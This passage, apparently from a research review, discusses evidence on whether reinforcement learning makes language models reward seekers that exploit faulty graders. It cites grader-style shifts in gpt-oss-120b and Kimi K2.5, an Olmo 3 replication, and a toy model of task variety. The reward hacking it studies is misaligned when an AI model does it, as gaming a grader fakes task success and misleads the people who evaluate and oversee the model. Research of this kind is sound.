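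Training on faulty graders seems to strengthen the shortcut more in some models than in others. In versions of two open models that had learned to exploit their graders, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

This evidence supports the model claim for the checkpoints tested, on tasks like these. It does not support the pipeline claim, because the checkpoints are successive stages of one run, and nobody has shown that another seed would produce an equally capable model that ignores its grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. But Olmo 3 and o3 differ in far more than their seeds, so this result does not show what another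 seed of o3's training run would produce.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures involved and tests it on several pipelines.

One such pressure may be variety in the training tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward, is more likely to emerge when training is more varied. Suppose 1,000 training episodes cover 100 kinds of task equally. A habit that helps with only one kind can earn reward in only 10 episodes, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all 1,000. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start.

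Doing what the developers intend also works across tasks, so a variety of tasks does not by itself favour following the grader. Following the grader earns more reward only on tasks where the grader makes mistakes, which is the structural conflict of Case 2. Where the grader is always right, the two strategies earn the same reward, as in Case 1.

The framework and the toy model are both about pipelines, but neither establishes the pipeline claim. If training favours reward-seeking strongly enough, every run will produce it, and the pipeline will be as predictable as the one whose models learned the location of the stars and moons. To test this, researchers would have to apply the retraining protocol to the reinforcement learning itself, using the invented documents as the stress test.
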